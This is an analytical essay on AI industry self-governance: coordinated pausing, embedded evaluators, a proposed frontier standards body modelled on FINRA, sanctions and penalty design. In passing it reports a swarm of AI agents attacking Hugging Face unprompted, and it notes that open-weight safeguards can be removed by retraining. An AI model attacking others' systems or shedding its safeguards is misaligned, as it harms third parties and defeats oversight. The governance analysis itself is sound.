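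Recruits and customers also have to know which companies are safer. A job applicant can read a published policy but usually cannot see whether anyone follows it. If she relies on the policy, a company can attract her by writing a good one and then neglecting it. Dirty chemical companies could benefit from a clean-sounding code in the same way. Employees find out after they join, and they can leave, but many will also have joined for the salary or the research.

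Customers probably put less pressure on developers than recruits do. A bank might choose a careful developer because it doesn't want an AI agent entering other companies' systems without permission. It has much less reason to pay extra for safeguards against biological weapons, because those safeguards protect everyone whether or not the bank pays. Some customers would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, which gives developers a reason to weaken their safeguards.

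Amodei's account is plausible but hard to check. He runs the company that benefits from the story, and he refers only to "practice X", without saying which practices spread or which companies adopted them. A competitor might also have adopted a practice because a government asked for it or because its own researchers wanted it. Separating these causes would require dated records of what each company did and why.

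Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Competitors may copy both its safety practices and its pace. He now argues for legislation that would limit how fast developers advance, so he evidently doesn't expect recruits, customers and journalists to slow the industry down by themselves.

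## Proposals for AI developers to police one another

The joint promises AI developers have made so far carry no penalties, and researchers and AI executives have proposed stricter arrangements. The proposals describe in detail how to test models, but most are vaguer about who would punish a developer that ignored the results.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett proposed, in *Coordinated pausing*, a five-step plan under which every developer would stop work on similar models when one frontier model turns out to be dangerous.

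1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
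5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

A developer defects if it skips the tests, hides a failure or keeps working during a pause, but not if its model simply fails a test. One company's failure also delays its rivals, so the plan somewhat resembles collective liability. Each developer wants the others' models to pass, which gives it a reason to share safety research. But a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to slow its competitors, and one that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up.

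Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan.

| Version | Who checks | What a developer risks by not pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Public criticism |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | A penalty set by contract |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | Damages for breaking its contract |
| Pausing required by law | A regulator | A fine |

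In the second version, an independent arbitrator settles disputes. If the other signatories receive the penalty, they make money by enforcing the agreement, whereas they would lose business by joining a boycott. This removes much of the second-order free riding, but it also gives them a reason to make false accusations, as compensation did among the Maghribi traders. Developers may also not be good at monitoring one another. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which having developers scrutinize one another was among the least popular ideas, although more respondents agreed with it than disagreed.

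A developer can also choose to pay the penalty rather than pause. If a pause would cost it 600 in lost sales and the penalty is 400, it is 200 better off paying the penalty and continuing to work. If the penalty is instead a tenth of its yearly revenue of 10,000, it would have to pay 1,000, so pausing would cost it less. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue for this reason.

The 2023 paper "Coordinated Pausing" proposes that AI developers pause some of their work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It presents a shared auditor as the most promising version of the scheme for now. The auditor would apply the same tests to every developer, tell the others about a failure and decide when work could resume. Only a contract would bind a developer that refused to pause, however, so the paper argues that pausing should eventually become a legal requirement.

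None of the three private versions penalises a company that never signs up. Alaga and Schuett advise against retaliating against such companies, citing competition law. In 2023 they also thought that a pause would not let Chinese companies catch up meaningfully, partly because those companies had trouble getting advanced chips. That has been harder to believe since July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a model that rivalled more expensive American ones (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

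### Amodei's plan and embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

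The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its promises and report incidents, but the three steps give them no power to punish it. In November Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He would probably want a government agency to enforce such a law. Earlier that year he had called for a federal agency that could block a model's release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

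Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing promises verifiable. An evaluator inside a company might notice an unannounced training run, and could find out whether a missed deadline was an honest mistake, which rivals would struggle to do. But when engineers saw operators sleeping at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, their complaints had no effect until they told the regulator, so an AI evaluator would also need a way to report to somebody with the power to act.

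OpenAI's version gives outsiders much less than an employee's access. On 16 November it announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that their tasks were narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make employees hesitate to report a hidden breach.

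The assessors can publish their findings only after OpenAI has removed confidential information. This protects legitimate secrets, but it could also let a company that broke a shared norm remove the evidence. One solution would be to send the full report to a regulator and publish the edited version. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

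In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that embedded evaluators will not work without government enforcement. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He also expects evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them to end up applying for jobs at the company they evaluate. These are good reasons not to rely on evaluators alone, but a regulator would also need evidence, so they are weaker reasons to reject evaluators altogether.

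Australia may provide the missing enforcer, but its proposals are not yet law. In November its government said it would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and it proposed a new regulator to enforce these rules. A parliamentary committee then recommended embedded evaluators, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). To encourage frankness, it also recommended barring regulators from using some compulsory disclosures to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently.

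### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026, The Information reported that the companies hoped to start it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It had apparently not launched by early December. Reports have not named any other members.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said publicly what the body could do to a company that ignored those standards.

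In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the US government would oversee. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger was serious enough.

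In the first stage, a developer that refused to take part would lose only some prestige. In the second, a developer that failed a test would lose access to the American market, presumably with the government enforcing the ban. The companies' current plan is closer to the first stage, because they are going ahead without federal oversight. Stan reports that the companies had wanted that oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

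The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises two problems that would make breaches hard to prove. Outside testers now see models only when a company allows it, one release at a time. The science of testing frontier models is also not settled, so a developer that failed could plausibly dispute the test. The article compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

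### How FINRA punishes a broker

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. Federal law generally requires firms that buy and sell securities for the public to belong to FINRA.

On 5 November 2026 FINRA fined a brokerage $4.2 million for several failures, including weak identity checks. The firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without a reasonable basis for believing it knew who the customers were. More than 50 customers had submitted a photograph of a landscape instead of an identity document, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026). The firm accepted the fine without admitting or denying the findings, and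 agreed to fix its identity checks and hire an independent consultant.

FINRA can also suspend or expel a firm. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business as a broker, because only members can legally serve the public. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities through a fast procedure before the SEC could review the decision.

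FINRA's staff investigate, its members pay for the work through their fees, and the law makes membership too valuable to lose. Enforcement therefore does not depend on brokers' willingness to give up business with a member that breaks the rules. The Standards Authority could also hire investigators and charge its members fees, but a developer it expelled could still sell its models.

FINRA's legal powers would be harder to copy. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The SEC regulates securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before an AI body could have powers like FINRA's.

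### What a coalition could withhold

Without such a law, a coalition would have to threaten a defector with the loss of something it needs. Developers do not seem to have jointly imposed any of the following sanctions on a rival over safety, so the table gives judgements based on how each market works.

| Sanction | Who controls it | Cost of using it | Effect on non-members | Effect on Chinese developers | Effect on open-weight models |
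|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of certification | A standards body or auditor | Small | Only if buyers or the law require a certificate | Only in markets that require one | None on copies people already have |
| Loss of shared safety information | Other developers | More danger for everyone | None | Little | Little |
| Loss of insurance | Insurers | Lost premiums | Strong if they need cover | Probably little | None on copies people already have |
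| Loss of cloud computing | Cloud providers | Lost rental fees | Strong if they rent computers | Only if they rent from a participating provider | Only on copies that the provider hosts |
| Loss of chips | Chip makers and governments | Lost sales | Strong, but slow | Partial | Delays new models |

Open-weight models are those that a developer lets anyone download, so a sanction can hurt the developer without taking the model out of use.

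Developers would have more reason to seek certification if it came with a legal benefit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If this protection saved a developer more than it cost to meet the standard, the developer would have a reason to join and to keep its certificate. If it lost the certificate, people harmed by its models could sue it for their own benefit.

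Ball would allow several competing certifiers, which could weaken the punishment because a developer that lost its certificate from a strict body might get another from a more lenient one. His proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards.

Insurers could refuse to cover a careless developer largely out of self-interest, since they would lose its premiums but avoid a bad risk. The nuclear industry's insurer had more power because the law required reactor owners to have insurance. A rich AI developer might go without insurance unless the law or its customers required it.

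Cloud providers could act much faster. Alaga and Schuett suggest changing their terms of service so that they can restrict computing during a pause. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules while a model is running, and finds that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. But he judges none of them adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Someone with the weights of an open model can also retrain it to remove built-in safeguards.

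A cloud provider that cuts off a defector loses a large customer, perhaps to a provider that did not take part, so the main providers would all have to join. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI, which increases the legal risk. They would also find it hard to punish one another this way, since Google, for example, can train its models in its own data centres.

Nvidia has little commercial reason to cut off a developer that wants its chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called warnings about AI "irresponsible" in September, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Even if Nvidia stopped selling to a developer, that developer could keep using the chips it already had.

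Governments have stronger tools, such as the US export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models in June 2026, although the company thought the controls excessive. Chinese developers would be harder to reach. Hassabis wants his rules to cover frontier models from every country, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies to submit their models. Keeping a model out of the American market would not affect its use in China.

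### The cost of punishing during a race

A developer that spends time or computing power on punishing a rival may fall behind. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han et al., 2021) models this problem as a race for a large prize, in which developers can move faster by skipping safety precautions, at the risk of a disaster. A careful developer can punish a careless one by slowing it down, but this also slows the punisher.

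Han and colleagues find that punishment can hold back unsafe developers, but it can also reduce innovation when the danger is low and fast development would be better for society. In several of the situations they study, rewarding careful developers encourages safety without this drawback.

A race also makes second-order free riding worse. Suppose A and B are careful, C is careless, and only one of them can win.

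| Who punishes C | A's chance of winning | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| A alone | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| A and B | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Developers A and B are both more likely to win if they punish C together than if neither does. But if B doesn't punish C, A lowers its chance of winning from 20 to 15 per cent by doing so alone. If B does punish C, A can raise its chance from 40 to 55 per cent by doing nothing. As a result, neither punishes C, and C is likely to win. A merchant who refused to hire a cheat lost at most the value of the cheat's work, whereas a developer that punishes alone could lose the market to a rival that did nothing.

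Developers could pay an outside body in advance to punish those that break shared norms, as brokers do through FINRA. They would then share the cost, and none would have to slow down more than the others.

### Heavy penalties and the decision to join

When membership is voluntary, a penalty heavy enough to stop cheating may also keep honest developers from joining, because they might be punished by mistake.

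Suppose membership is worth 50 a year to a developer and following the rules costs it 20. If it joins and secretly breaks the rules, it saves the 20 and gains another 30 from moving faster. The body penalises half of the cheats and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the honest members. With a penalty of F, the developer can expect:

- 30 − 0.05F if it joins and follows the rules
- 80 − 0.5F if it joins and cheats
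- 0 if it stays out

A developer does better by being honest than by cheating if the penalty, F, is more than about 111, and does better by joining than by staying out if F is less than 600. Any penalty between the two gives developers reason both to join and to be honest, but the range depends heavily on how accurate the body is.

| Cheats penalised | Honest members penalised | Smallest penalty that stops cheating | Largest penalty honest members accept |
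|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 111 | 600 |
| 50% | 20% | 167 | 150 |
| 80% | 20% | 83 | 150 |

No penalty works in the second row, because one large enough to stop cheating drives honest developers away. Catching more of the cheats solves the problem in the third row, and making fewer mistakes would also solve it. Embedded evaluators with real access could help with both, which is a strong argument for using them.

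The range of workable penalties also shrinks if important rivals stay out, because a developer gains less from a pacing agreement when a competitor outside it can keep racing. If membership is worth only 25, honest developers will accept a penalty of at most 100, even when mistakes are as rare as in the first row. Deterring cheating still takes a penalty of 111, so the agreement fails.

A law can make staying out of the coalition more expensive. If staying out cost a developer 100 a year in American sales, honest members in the second row would accept a penalty of up to 650. A penalty of 200 would then work despite the frequent mistakes. FINRA is in this position because a broker that dislikes its penalties cannot leave and stay in business. But honest members would still be penalized by mistake, so a fair appeal is more important when membership is compulsory.

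### Whether large developers would write rules against smaller ones

The day after Amodei published his September essay, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the big companies' plans, accusing the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to CNA, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, also warns against a system that locks in a few established companies. He thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a part but cannot replace public oversight.

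Rules can hurt small companies even when they apply equally to everyone. If a rule required testing that cost each developer 30 a year, a company with annual revenue of 1,000 would spend 3% of it on testing, while one with revenue of 60 would spend half. The large company might support the rule partly for that reason. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Amodei, who wants the government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted.

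Hassabis's proposal addresses part of this objection. Models below the frontier would be exempt, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would also regularly update its definition of the frontier. Ball points out that a fixed threshold soon covers smaller companies as the technology improves. Developers could also share the cost of testing in proportion to revenue, in which case the smaller company in the example would pay about 3.4 instead of 30.

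An exemption would not help a company that was trying to catch up. Cohere would come under the rules as soon as its models could compete with the leaders' models. Three of those leaders are designing the Standards Authority and could choose tests that suit their own models. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests using AI companies' money only for shared testing equipment, not for writing the standards.

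FINRA offers some protection because its rules have required public members of its board to outnumber industry members, a requirement that dates from a case the SEC brought against FINRA's predecessor. That protection may not last, since Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority.

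Gomez's objection applies more strongly to the Standards Authority as its founders now plan it than to a body under federal oversight. A smaller developer that thought a test was unfair could not ask an agency like the SEC to overrule the authority, and public reports have not mentioned any independent appeal.
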